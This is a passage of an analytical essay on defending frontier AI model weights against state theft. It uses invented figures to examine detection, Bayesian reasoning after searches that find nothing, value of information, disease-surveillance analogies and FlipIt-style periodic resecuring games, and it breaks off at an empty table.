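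Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu found that a company with a well-configured detection system should relax its firewall. In their example, the firewall should stop 55% of illegitimate outsiders on its own but only 49% with a detection system behind it. Relaxing the firewall lets in more legitimate users, and the detection system deters those who get in from hacking. A developer facing a state should be wary of copying this, because deterrence relies on a penalty the state may not expect.

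Other prevention makes detection more valuable. Winn Schwartau, a security author, proposed a rule for what he called time-based security: a system is secure if its protection holds for longer than it takes to detect an attack and respond to it. In symbols,

P > D + R

where P is the time the protection lasts, D the time until detection and R the time the response takes. For the invented developer, P is the 20 days that copying takes, if D also counts from the moment copying begins. An alarm on day 12 with a five-day response would save the weights, while an alarm on day 17 would not.

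Nobody knows D in advance, so turning the rule into a probability makes it more useful for budgeting. The stop probability, s, is the chance that D + R is less than P, given that an alarm comes at all. Suppose P is 20 days, the response takes 5 days, and an alarm is equally likely to come at any time in the first 30 days after copying begins. The alarm then has to come in the first 15 days, so s is 15/30, or 0.5.

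If an egress limit stretches the copying to 32 days, the alarm can come at any time in the first 27 days, and s rises to 0.9. In the table, spending plus remaining loss falls from $946 million to $791 million, so the limit is worth up to $155 million a year. The best amount to spend on detection rises from $76 million to $175 million. Prevention and detection are complements in this case, since without detectors the same limit would only delay the thief by 12 days.

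That estimate is probably too high. Two terabytes over 32 days is about 63 gigabytes a day instead of 100, and a smaller daily flow may be less likely to set off an alarm. The limit would also hinder some legitimate work, and that cost must be subtracted from the $155 million.

The speed of the response matters as much as the speed of the copying. If the security team needs 15 days to confirm an alarm and cut off the intruder, a delay that false alarms can cause, the alarm has to come in the first five days to stop the theft. The probability of stopping it is then 5/30, or about 0.17. This is just below the threshold of 0.18, so the developer should buy no detectors until its team is faster.

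### Waiting to see where attacks land

So far the developer has bought all its protection in advance. Many companies instead fix a weakness after someone has exploited it. Böhme and Moore (2010) argued in *The Iterated Weakest Link* that this can be a rational way to save money, even if it looks careless from outside. In their model, an attacker repeatedly targets the weakest point of a system, and the defender is uncertain which point that is. A defender who can invest again in each round may initially protect fewer points, wait for an attack to reveal the weakest one, and then fix it.

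In a hypothetical example, a company has ten possible weak points, each of which costs $10 million to fix. Attackers will use only three of them, but the company doesn't know which three. Fixing all ten in advance costs $100 million. If the company instead fixes each weak point after the first attack on it, and each attack does $5 million of damage, it pays 3 × ($5 million + $10 million), or $45 million, which saves $55 million.

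This works only if the company notices the attacks. Suppose it notices each one with probability q and keeps losing $5 million per attack until it does. On average, a weak point then suffers 1/q attacks before the company fixes it, and the total cost in millions of dollars is

3 × (5/q + 10)

At q = 0.5 the company pays $60 million, so waiting is still cheaper than fixing everything. At q = 0.1 it pays $180 million. Waiting stops being worthwhile when q falls below about 0.21. If the company never notices an attack, its losses continue until the attackers stop.

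A developer of frontier models is in a worse position for two reasons. If a state's thefts leave no visible loss, q may be close to zero, so the developer could leave a weak point open year after year. Even if it noticed every theft, it would lose $10 billion before learning which weak point to fix first, while fixing all of them in the example would cost $100 million.

This puts the developer closer to the static version of the model, in which the defender has only one chance to protect the system. In that version, as uncertainty about the weakest point grows, the defender at first protects more points, but beyond a certain level it protects none because it no longer knows where the money would help.

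A developer can avoid that outcome by finding its weak points before an attacker does. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extended the iterated weakest link model by adding investment in secure software engineering before a product is in use. This investment reduces the defender's uncertainty about vulnerabilities and raises the attacker's costs. In the example with ten weak points, knowing in advance which three to fix would cut the cost from $100 million to $30 million, so a company that never notices attacks should be willing to pay testers up to $70 million for that information. A company that notices every attack should pay them at most $15 million, because waiting would cost it only $45 million.

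## Decision theory: the worth of a search that finds no theft

In the calculations so far, an alarm that came after the theft was worth nothing. That assumption is too strict, because a developer that learns of a theft in December can still change what it does in January. Suppose the invented developer searches its records at the end of each year for signs that somebody copied the weights. Most of these searches will find nothing, and the developer then has to decide how far to trust the result and whether the search was worth its price.

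### How far silence lowers the probability

Before any further spending on prevention, the probability of a theft in a given year is 0.3. Suppose the search has a sensitivity of 0.5 and never raises a false alarm. These figures, like all the others for this developer, are invented. Among 100 developers in this position, 30 would have their weights stolen, and the search would expose 15 of those thefts. The other 85 would find nothing, including 15 whose weights had been stolen. A developer whose search finds nothing should therefore put the probability of a theft at 15/85, or about 0.18.

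This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. If p is the prior probability, c the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the probability of a theft after a silent search is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

and after an alarm it is

pc / [pc + (1 − p)f]

If the false-alarm probability f is zero, an alarm proves that a theft occurred. If f is 0.2, an alarm raises the probability of theft from 0.3 to only 0.52, and silence lowers it to 0.21. An alarm raises the probability and silence lowers it as long as an alarm is more likely after a theft than without one, but neither is necessarily conclusive.

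"We found no evidence of theft" means little until the developer gives the sensitivity of its search. If there are no false alarms, a search that finds nothing leaves the probability of theft at 0.29 when the sensitivity is 0.05 and at 0.02 when it is 0.95.

Some thefts may be invisible to every sensor the developer has, for example because the intruder controls the machines that keep the logs. Suppose this is true of 40% of successful thefts. Even if a search would catch all the others, finding nothing would leave the probability of theft at 0.12/0.82, or about 0.15. More monitoring with the same sensors could not lower that probability, but prevention could. If prevention halved the prior from 0.30 to 0.15, the probability after the same search would be about 0.07.

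### Searching again

A second search helps most if it can catch what the first one missed. If two searches each have a sensitivity of 0.5 and miss thefts independently of each other, both miss a theft only a quarter of the time. Detectors on the same network are rarely independent. They often read the same logs, so an intruder who evades one may evade them all.

The table compares fully independent searches with searches that share a blind spot. In the last column, 40% of thefts are invisible to every search, and each search independently catches five-sixths of the rest, so its overall sensitivity is still 0.5.

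| Silent searches | Probability of theft if misses are independent | Probability of theft if 40% of thefts are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.15 |

Nobody could tell the two cases apart after one search. After ten, a developer that wrongly assumed the searches were independent would think a theft almost impossible when its real probability was about one in seven.

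Uncertainty about the sensitivity has a similar effect. Suppose the developer thinks its search has a sensitivity of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. The average is 0.5, so one search that finds nothing leaves the probability of theft at 0.18, the same as if the sensitivity were known to be 0.5. But ten searches that find nothing leave it at 0.07, compared with 0.0004 for a known sensitivity of 0.5, because a search with a sensitivity of 0.1 could easily miss the same theft ten times.

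If the developer is unwilling to give even odds and says only that the sensitivity lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the probability of theft after one search that finds nothing could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.28. The developer could estimate the sensitivity by running tests with staged intrusions.

### False alarms and rare events

False alarms have been a minor nuisance so far, but they become a much bigger problem when a detector classifies single events, because very few events in a network involve an intruder. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated the effect for a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 came from an intruder.

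When innocent records outnumber records of intrusions by 50,000 to one, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on 1 innocent record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, the share would fall to 58%. But if it caught every intrusion and its false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and people would ignore them.

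Axelsson thought most people would lose faith in a detector if half its alarms were false. This guess was less certain than his arithmetic, because he found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms and relied instead on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships.

His example also shows that when so few records come from intrusions, a record that sets off no alarm is almost certainly innocent, however good or bad the detector is. Even if the detector never raised an alarm, 99.998% of the records it passed would be innocent. A developer could truthfully quote a figure like that without having searched for anything.

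The invented developer's prior of 0.3 is much higher because it covers a whole year, but false alarms also add up over a year. Suppose a detector produces one result a day and raises a false alarm on 1% of days without a theft. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 97%. If the detector also has a 30% chance of raising an alarm on each of the 20 days of copying, it would almost certainly catch a theft. Even so, at least one alarm during the year would raise the probability of theft only from 0.30 to 0.31.

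Some rules work better than acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposed waiting-time policies as an alternative. Suppose, for example, that the developer acts only after alarms on two consecutive days. If false alarms on different days are independent, the chance of a false double alarm in a year is about 3.5%, and a double alarm raises the probability of theft to about 0.90. But the developer then catches only about 77% of thefts and responds a day later, which matters if the thief is still copying.

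Another remedy is to investigate each alarm before counting it. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued for analyzing false alarms as deeply as real ones. Investigation can bring the false-alarm rate of the whole search close to zero, but investigators who have seen hundreds of false alarms may dismiss a real one.

### What the answer is worth

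A probability is useful to the developer if it changes a decision. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, the usual measure of the *value of information* for someone neutral about risk is the expected monetary benefit of learning the answer before choosing. For someone who isn't neutral about risk, one definition is the buying price, the most that person should pay for the answer. The paper traces this definition to Ronald Howard's work in the 1960s.

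Suppose the developer can take a precaution that costs $1 billion, such as releasing its next model early so that a stolen one becomes outdated sooner. If a theft has occurred, this averts $5 billion of the $10 billion loss. If not, the money is wasted. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of theft is above 0.2.

At a probability of 0.3, the developer should take the precaution without searching. It averts $1.5 billion in losses on average, for a net gain of $500 million. If the developer could know whether a theft had occurred, it would save the precaution's $1 billion cost in the 70% of cases without a theft, so certainty is worth $700 million.

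An imperfect search is worth much less than a perfect one. If its sensitivity is below about 0.42, the probability of theft stays above 0.2 even when the search finds nothing. The developer should then take the precaution whatever the search finds, so the search has no value for this choice.

| Sensitivity (no false alarms) | Probability of theft after silence | Best choice after silence | Value of the search ($ million) |
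|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.24 | take the precaution | 0 |
| 0.42 | 0.20 | either | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | skip it | 100 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | skip it | 220 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | skip it | 460 |
| 1 | 0 | skip it | 700 |

If 40% of thefts are invisible, a search can detect at most 60% of them. The developer then can't do better than the row for 0.6, and can't obtain $480 million of the value of certainty.

The $100 million for a sensitivity of 0.5 is a small difference between two large amounts. The developer skips the precaution 85% of the time, which saves $850 million on average. But in 15% of all cases it skips the precaution after a theft, which costs $750 million on average in avoidable losses. A developer that fears very large losses might reasonably take the precaution even when the search finds no theft.

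Small defects in the search can also eliminate its $100 million value. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 reduces the value to $30 million, and a rate above about 0.14 reduces it to zero. If investigators wrongly dismiss one real alarm in five, the sensitivity falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the search is again worth nothing.

A developer that overestimates its search can lose money by trusting it. If it believes the sensitivity is 0.5 but the true figure is 0.1, skipping the precaution after the search finds nothing leaves it $380 million worse off on average than if it had never searched. In standard theory, free information can't hurt people who know how reliable it is. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, study decision-makers who only partly know how reliable their information is.

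### When only an alarm matters

The results change if the developer has already spent $448 million on prevention, the best amount if it buys only prevention. The probability of a theft is then about 0.055, and the developer wouldn't take the $1 billion precaution without a warning, so only an alarm would change its decision. Detecting a theft is worth $4 billion, the $5 billion averted minus the cost of the precaution, so even a weak search has some value. A search with a sensitivity of 0.5 is worth about $110 million.

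This also changes the earlier advice to buy no detectors if the stop probability is below 0.18. On the same invented sensitivity curve, the first $1 million spent on detection raises sensitivity by one percentage point, which is worth about $2.2 million here even if every alarm comes too late to stop the copying. With prevention held at $448 million, late alarms alone justify spending about $48 million on detection. This depends on having a useful response to a theft. If the precaution averted less than $1 billion in losses, which is what it costs, late alarms would again be worth nothing for this choice.

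### Choices that could turn on the answer

Besides the $1 billion precaution, the developer can take other actions, each worthwhile above a different probability of theft. The next table uses the earlier prior of 0.3 and the search with a sensitivity of 0.5 and no false alarms. The costs and benefits are invented.

| Choice | Cost ($ million) | Loss averted if there was a theft ($ million) | Pays above a probability of | Without a search | After silence | Value of the search ($ million) |
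|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all passwords and keys | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | do it | do it | 0 |
| Rebuild the machines that hold the weights | 250 | 1,000 | 0.25 | do it | skip it | 63 |
| Move the next model to a separate data centre | 2,000 | 5,000 | 0.40 | skip it | skip it | 450 |

The developer should replace passwords without waiting for evidence, because doing so costs so little. Only an alarm would justify the expense of the data centre. A search that finds nothing can change a decision only if the action becomes worthwhile at a probability of theft between 0.18 and 0.3, which is a narrow range.

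Several harder decisions could also depend on the answer. The developer has to decide whether to warn its government, and it may have to decide whether to hire outside investigators or let an employee keep their access during an inquiry. It also has to set next year's security budget, and a theft would be evidence that it had underestimated the attackers' chance of success. If several of these decisions depend on one search, the search can be worth more than any single row in the table indicates.

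### Comparing two searches

Which of two searches is better can depend on what the developer is deciding. Suppose one search has a sensitivity of 0.5 and no false alarms, and a second has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. For the $1 billion precaution, the first search is worth $100 million and the second $320 million. If the precaution instead cost $3.5 billion and still averted $5 billion in losses, the first search would be worth $225 million. The second would be worth nothing, because its alarm would raise the probability of theft only to 0.63, below the 0.7 needed to justify the cost.

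In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) asked when one source of evidence is better than another for every decision. He called one experiment more informative than a second if, in any decision problem, someone who sees the result of the first can do at least as well as someone who sees the result of the second. This is true if one could reproduce the second experiment by adding random noise to the result of the first. For example, a search that ignores one in five of the cautious search's alarms at random can't be better than the cautious search for any purpose.

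When there are only two states, such as theft and no theft, Blackwell proved that the converse also holds. If one experiment is better for every decision, adding noise to it can reproduce the other. Blackwell noted in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) that the comparison in this case depends only on the two kinds of error, which here are missed thefts and false alarms. The cautious search raises fewer false alarms, but the jumpy one misses fewer thefts. Adding noise to either search can't reproduce the other, so the developer can't rank them until it knows which decision they are for.

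Blackwell also showed that replacing one of several independent experiments with a more informative one never makes the combination less informative. This rule doesn't hold for detectors that share blind spots. Suppose the developer already has the cautious search. A second search that catches exactly the same thefts adds nothing. One that catches only 20% of thefts, all missed by the first, would be worthless alone for deciding on the $1 billion precaution, but adding it to the first search raises the sensitivity to 0.7 and the value from $100 million to $340 million.

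### Showing that a country is free of a parasite

For about four decades, vets have worked on a similar problem: how to show that a country is free of a disease it has never found. A country may have to show this to trade animals or to keep strict import rules. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) described the task as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence" in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*. Absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal, so vets estimate probabilities instead. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains that EU rules on classical scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats, now refer to "negligible risk" rather than to "free" countries.

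The method starts with an assumption called the *design prevalence*, the smallest share of animals that would be infected if the disease were present. If that share is P, the test has sensitivity c, and vets test n animals, the chance of finding at least one case is

1 − (1 − cP)ⁿ

Vets then apply Bayes' rule to a survey that found nothing, as the developer did. They investigate every positive test until they confirm or dismiss it, so they can treat the whole system's false-alarm rate as zero.

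Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues used this method for the fox tapeworm, a parasite that can cause a fatal disease in people, in *Combining information from surveys of several species* (2011). Sweden, Finland and Norway had never found the parasite and wanted to keep their rules on deworming imported pets. The researchers started from even odds in 2000 that Sweden was free of it. After combining ten years of tests on foxes, raccoon dogs, pigs, wild boars and rodents, they put the probability at 0.99 at the end of 2009.

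Most of the evidence came from about 3,000 foxes. Swedish meat inspectors also inspected about 88,000 pigs and 207,000 wild boars, but pigs are rarely infected and the inspectors weren't familiar with the parasite. In any one year, inspecting the pigs had less than a 1% chance of revealing the parasite, and inspecting the boars had at most about a 3% chance. A company that collects billions of log records may also learn little from them if few would look different after a theft.

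The estimate of 0.99 came out in February 2011. *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method* dates Sweden's first detection of the parasite to the same month. The parasite was in a fox shot on the west coast in 2010, according to *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden* (Miller, Olsson and colleagues, 2016). A national survey then found it in 3 of 2,985 foxes, in three different regions.

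The arithmetic was sound, but the 0.99 depended on a design prevalence of 1% in foxes, and the actual prevalence turned out to be about 0.1%. A perfect test on 300 foxes has a 95% chance of finding at least one infected animal if 1 in 100 is infected, but only a 26% chance if 1 in 1,000 is. Wahlström and colleagues had already calculated that with a design prevalence of 0.05%, the probability that Sweden was free of the parasite fell to 0.54, and they suggested that it might already be there below the assumed level. It could have arrived after 2009, though finding it in three separate regions so soon makes that less likely.

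A developer's equivalent of the design prevalence is the faintest trace it assumes a theft would leave. A search might be very likely to find a thief who moves 100 gigabytes a day but very unlikely to find one who moves 5. The developer should state its assumption next to the result and say how the result changes if the thief is more careful. Unlike a tapeworm, an intelligence agency may know exactly what the detectors look for and could adapt to avoid them.

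Searching where the parasite was likely to be helped a great deal in Sweden. Miller and colleagues collected fox droppings from fields inhabited by the voles that probably carry the parasite, and found it in 41 of 714 samples. They found it in all four regions they studied, including two where the national survey hadn't. At one site, 13 of 25 samples were positive. A developer with few investigators could likewise concentrate on the machines that hold the weights and those machines' outgoing connections.

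Vets also allow for the chance that a disease arrives after the last survey. In the model Wahlström and colleagues used, the probability of infection at the start of a new year is

q + r − qr

where q is the probability left after last year's survey and r is the chance of a new introduction. The same formula gives an uncomfortable result for the developer. If each year brings a new 0.3 chance of theft, and each yearly search has an independent 0.5 chance of revealing any theft so far, the probability that a theft has occurred at some point is 0.18 after one silent year, 0.27 after two and 0.32 after three. It keeps rising towards 0.43, even though no search has ever found anything. This assumes that traces of old thefts never fade. If they do fade, the probability rises further.

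Claims of freedom from disease therefore expire. *Annual assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2026* (Rusinà and Zancanaro, 2026) is the sixteenth EU assessment of fox tapeworm surveillance in Finland, Ireland, Northern Ireland and Norway. Sweden is no longer included.

### Evidence from outside the network

A theft that left no trace in the developer's network might still show up elsewhere, for example if a rival's models suddenly improved. Such a signal's *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing it after a theft divided by the probability of seeing it without one. Multiplying the prior odds of theft by this ratio gives the updated odds.

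After the search finds no theft, the odds of theft are 0.15 to 0.70, or about 0.21, which is a probability of about 0.18. Suppose a rival would make a sudden leap with a probability of 0.6 if it had the weights and 0.1 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 6, so a leap would raise the probability of theft to 0.56.

But a rival can also improve quickly through distillation, which uses only the model's answers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on a large scale, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and that this significantly shortened the time they needed to develop models.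 For example, Moonshot AI allegedly used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

The advisory is not convincing in every detail, since it lists GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. Even so, distillation is a plausible explanation for sudden progress. If it raises the chance of a leap without a theft from 0.1 to 0.5, the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1.2. The leap then raises the probability of theft only from 0.18 to just over 0.20, barely enough to justify the $1 billion precaution.

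The developer can narrow this down by checking its own service for signs of distillation. If it finds heavy, systematic use by accounts linked to the rival, distillation becomes the more likely explanation for the leap. Finding none makes theft only slightly more likely, because NSA, CISA and FBI say the companies spread their requests over many providers and hid behind proxies. Evidence of distillation doesn't rule out theft, since a rival could do both.

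A fingerprint would be stronger evidence. A fingerprint is a distinctive pattern in a model's answers, planted or accidental, that unrelated models almost never share. If a test finds the pattern in 80% of stolen copies and 0.1% of unrelated models, the likelihood ratio is 800, and a match would raise the probability of theft from 0.18 to above 0.99.

Distillation weakens this evidence too, because the imitation may pick up the original's patterns. If there is a 50% chance that the rival distilled the model, and distillation passes on the pattern one time in ten, the likelihood ratio drops to about 16 and the probability of theft after a match to about 0.77. The developer should therefore look for patterns that are preserved when the weights are copied but not when another model is trained on the original's answers.

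The search also requires the ability to query the suspect model. This is easy when a company sells access to its model, but not when a state keeps a stolen copy to itself. In that case, finding no match does not change the probability of theft.

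## Game theory: stealthy takeover and periodic resecuring

A developer that can't tell whether an intruder is in its network can still throw the intruder out by rebuilding its machines from clean copies and replacing its keys and passwords on a schedule. Such *resecuring* limits how long a hidden intruder can stay, though it doesn't stop anyone from getting in or reveal who did. In *FlipIt*, van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) presented a game for working out how often to resecure. Most of them worked for the security company RSA, which had suffered a stealthy attack in 2011.

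### The rules and the equilibrium

An attacker and a defender compete for a resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, which is a break-in for the attacker and a reset for the defender. Every move has a cost, and neither player sees the other's moves. Van Dijk and colleagues imagined that each player has a button that makes a move and a light that flashes if the move took control from the other player. If the light stays dark, the player already had control and the move was wasted.

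A player's payoff is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moves. Costs are in units of time, so a move that costs 1.5 days cancels out 1.5 days of control.

One simple strategy is to move at regular intervals after a random start. Suppose the defender resets every d days and the attacker breaks in every a days, where a is at least d. The chance that a break-in falls between two particular resets is d/a. On average it comes halfway between them, so the attacker has control for a share d/(2a) of the time. If a reset costs k and a break-in costs c, the payoffs are

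- Defender: 1 − d/(2a) − k/d
- Attacker: d/(2a) − c/a, which equals (d/2 − c)/a

Each break-in gives the attacker d/2 days of control on average and costs c, so the attacker should break in more often if d is more than 2c and give up if d is less than 2c. In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own interval. If resets cost no more than break-ins, this happens when the defender resets every 2c days and the attacker breaks in every 2c²/k days. If break-ins cost less, the attacker breaks in every 2k days and the defender resets every 2k²/c days.

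The first row of this table is the paper's own example, and the other rows follow from the same formulas.

| Cost of a reset | Cost of a break-in | Days between resets | Days between break-ins | Attacker's share of time | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

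The defender in the first row can do better by resetting slightly more often than every three days and making sure the attacker knows it. Every break-in would then lose the attacker money, so a rational attacker would stop. The defender would have control all the time and spend about 1/3 on resets, so its payoff would double to almost 2/3.

### Predictable resets

These results assume that the attacker can't see the resets. Often the attacker can, for example when a stolen password stops working. An attacker who learns when the last reset happened and knows the schedule can break in again right after each one. The defender then keeps paying for resets but almost never has control.

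With a fixed schedule, the defender can respond only by resetting more often. Each break-in now gives the attacker the whole interval instead of half of it, so to drive the attacker out, the defender has to reset more often than every c days instead of every 2c days. In the first row of the table, that means every 1.5 days instead of every 3, and the defender's payoff falls back from 2/3 to 1/3.

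Keeping the schedule secret may not help for long. Feng, Zheng and colleagues pointed out in *Stealthy Attacks with Insider Information* that an attacker who notices only some of the resets can still work out the interval. If the attacker notices resets 60 days apart and then 90 days apart, both gaps must be multiples of the interval, and so must the 30-day difference between them. An attacker who restarts the timing of the attack every 30 days will therefore stay in step with the defender.

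A defender that can't afford to reset that fast should choose its intervals at random. Van Dijk and colleagues studied exponential intervals, for which the chance of a reset in the next hour is the same however long ago the last one was, so knowing when the last reset happened doesn't help the attacker. If both players' moves cost the same, the defender's payoff is about 0.13, compared with zero for a fixed schedule. In simulations, the defender did better by waiting a fixed time after each reset before starting the random wait, which raised its payoff from 0.33 to 0.63 with the costs in the first row.

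### Changing keys and rebuilding machines

Several of the same researchers applied the game to everyday security in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues). They considered a company with 10,000 cryptographic keys, each protecting one employee's documents. An attack that steals all the keys costs $10,000 and earns the attacker $4 per key per year, or $40,000 a year in total, so the attacker needs three months of access to break even. If the company replaces the keys slightly more often than every three months, a rational attacker won't try. Each replacement costs $1 per key, so the company spends about $4 per key per year. If the attacker can't see when the keys change, replacing them every six months is often enough, which halves the cost.

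They then gave the company a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing the theft of any one key, so a thief who takes all 10,000 goes unnoticed only 37% of the time. The company can now wait 248 days between key changes, which lowers the cost to $1.47 per key per year. On these figures, detection is worth about $2.50 per key per year, or $25,000 for all 10,000 keys. If monitoring costs more than that, the company should do without it and change its keys more often.

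But this calculation assumes that whatever the thief stole is worth nothing once the company discovers the theft. That is plausible for a key, which the company can replace, but not for model weights.

Resets are most useful when they take little time and effort. Bowers and colleagues favoured virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. Staff can restore one from a clean copy in a couple of minutes, whereas a physical machine needs a full wipe and reinstallation. The researchers also suggested splitting a secret among several servers, so that an attacker has to break into all of them.

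The best interval between resets can change abruptly with the costs. In one example involving email passwords, a reset costs $17 and control of an account is worth $2 a day. If stealing the password costs the attacker $18, the company should reset it every 66 days on average. If stealing it costs $20, the company should reset it every 10 days on average, because driving the attacker out becomes worth the expense.

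### Several servers

*FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extended the game to several resources and found that the best timing for resets depends on how many resources the attacker needs. If the attacker needs all of them at once, the defender should reset them at different times, so that at least one is usually safe. If any one is enough, the defender should reset them together.

Suppose there are three servers, and both players move at random times and equally often on each. The table follows from the paper's formulas for an attacker that coordinates its break-ins if it needs all three servers and makes them separately if it needs only one.

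| Attacker needs | Attacker's share of time if resets are separate | Attacker's share if resets are simultaneous |
|---|---|---|
| All three servers | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Any one server | 7/8 | 3/4 |

A developer with a full copy of its weights on each server is in the second situation and should rebuild the servers together. Splitting the weights among the servers resembles the first situation, except that a thief doesn't need to control all the servers at once and can copy one part in March and another in June. Resetting the servers separately therefore protects split weights less well than the game suggests.

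### Slow attacks, leaks and incomplete resets

In the original game, a break-in succeeds instantly. In *Mitigating covert compromises*, Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags (2013) studied attacks that take time to succeed and are too expensive or technically impossible for an ordinary organisation to detect. Feng and colleagues report that if the attacker sees every reset but needs time to take control, a defender who resets on a fixed schedule and an attacker who attacks immediately are each making the best response to the other.

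The advice to randomise resets reverses if an attack takes longer than the interval between them. A fixed schedule then stops even an attacker who starts right after each reset, while a random schedule with the same average interval would sometimes leave a gap long enough for the attack to succeed.

Feng and colleagues studied an attacker who takes control instantly but notices each reset only after a delay. If the defender uses exponentially distributed intervals between resets, the attacker gives up when the average interval is shorter than the average delay plus the time in control needed to make a break-in worthwhile. For example, if a break-in needs to yield 10 days of control to be worthwhile and the attacker takes an average of 15 days to notice a reset, the defender has to reset more often than every 25 days on average to make the attacker give up. An insider who tips off the attacker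 shortens the delay, so the defender has to reset more often. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) also adds insiders to the game, building on the version with regular intervals.

The version closest to the theft of weights is *FlipLeakage* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2016). The attacker needs a random amount of time to take over the system and gains information while doing so. A reset may remove only part of the attacker's foothold, and it can't undo a leak that has already happened. Farhang and Grossklags found that the defender should reset less often when resets cost more. In their numerical examples, the defender should reset more often when the attacker can take over the system faster.

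But their attacker still profits from staying in the system after taking it over, while a thief who has a complete copy of the weights can leave.

### When the thief needs only one copy

Van Dijk and colleagues wrote that their game can model an attacker who wants lasting control, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission". Stealing model weights is much closer to a one-time mission. A reset restores the developer's control of the system but doesn't recover a stolen copy, so the thief's share of time in control is the wrong measure. Suppose copying the weights takes 20 days and must be done in one stretch. A thief who has control half the time will never finish if each stretch lasts 10 days, but will finish in the first stretch if each lasts 40.

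What matters is whether the copying finishes before the next reset. Suppose the invented developer resets every R days and the thief gets in at a random moment between two resets. The time left until the next reset is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to R days. If copying takes 20 days and R is more than 20, the chance that it finishes is

1 − 20/R

In the next table, the developer has already spent $448 million on prevention, leaving an expected loss of $548 million a year. A reset costs $10 million, the price given earlier for replacing all passwords and keys, and we assume for now that it removes every intruder. All these figures are invented.

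| Days between resets | Chance that the copy finishes | Yearly cost of resets ($ million) | Resets plus remaining loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resets | 1.00 | 0 | 548 |
| 90 | 0.78 | 41 | 467 |
| 60 | 0.67 | 61 | 426 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 122 | 304 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 146 | 256 |
| 20 | 0 | 183 | 183 |
| 15 | 0 | 243 | 243 |

A reset every 90 days, a common interval for changing passwords, leaves most of the risk in place. Down to 20 days, each additional reset per year prevents the same amount of loss:

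$548 million × 20/365 = $30 million

The developer should therefore reset every 20 days if a reset costs less than $30 million and never if it costs more. Intermediate intervals are never best in this example. If a limit on outbound data lengthened the copying to 32 days, each reset would be worth up to $48 million, and the developer could wait 32 days between resets.

Random intervals would be a mistake here. If they averaged 20 days and followed an exponential distribution, 37% would be longer than 20 days.

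Frequent resets might also deter a state from trying. If a state spends $10 million on an attempt to steal weights worth $1 billion to it, as in the earlier figures, the attempt stops being profitable once resets come more often than about every 22 days. A state that values the weights more would be deterred only by an interval even closer to 20 days.

### How a thief can defeat the resets

The formula fails if the thief can return immediately after each reset, because the whole interval is then available for copying. Resetting every 30 days gives no protection against such a thief, but resetting slightly more often than every 20 days still works. If returning takes five days, the developer can wait up to 25 days between resets. A thief who returns at random moments gets a new chance in each interval. With resets every 30 days, the chance of finishing within three intervals is 1 − (2/3)³,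 or about 70%.

Partial copies are a bigger problem. The weights of a finished model don't change, so a thief can save the first part, return after the reset and copy the rest. If resets happen every 20 days and the thief needs five days to get back in, the thief has 15 days to copy in each interval and finishes in the second. Resetting every 10 days would stretch the copying over four intervals. Each return requires another break-in, which prevention might stop or detection might catch. But resets alone can block the thief only if they come faster than the thief can get back in.

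An intruder may also survive the reset, for example on a machine that nobody rebuilt. Suppose each reset has a 0.2 chance of missing an intruder. If the misses are independent, resetting every 10 days lowers the chance of an uninterrupted 20-day copy to 0.04, because the intruder has to survive two resets. But if the same fifth of intruders survives every time, the chance stays at 0.2 however often the developer resets.

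### Resets or better detectors

Resets every 20 days, at $10 million each, pay for themselves if they stop at least a third of the thefts that would otherwise succeed, but they have to stop more than that to be a better choice than detection. The next table keeps prevention at $448 million and uses the same invented detector curve as before. It also includes the value of late alarms, which let the developer take the $1 billion precaution from the previous section.

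| Stop probability | Best spending on detection ($ million) | Yearly gain after that cost ($ million) | Share of thefts that resets must stop to gain more |
|---|---|---|---|
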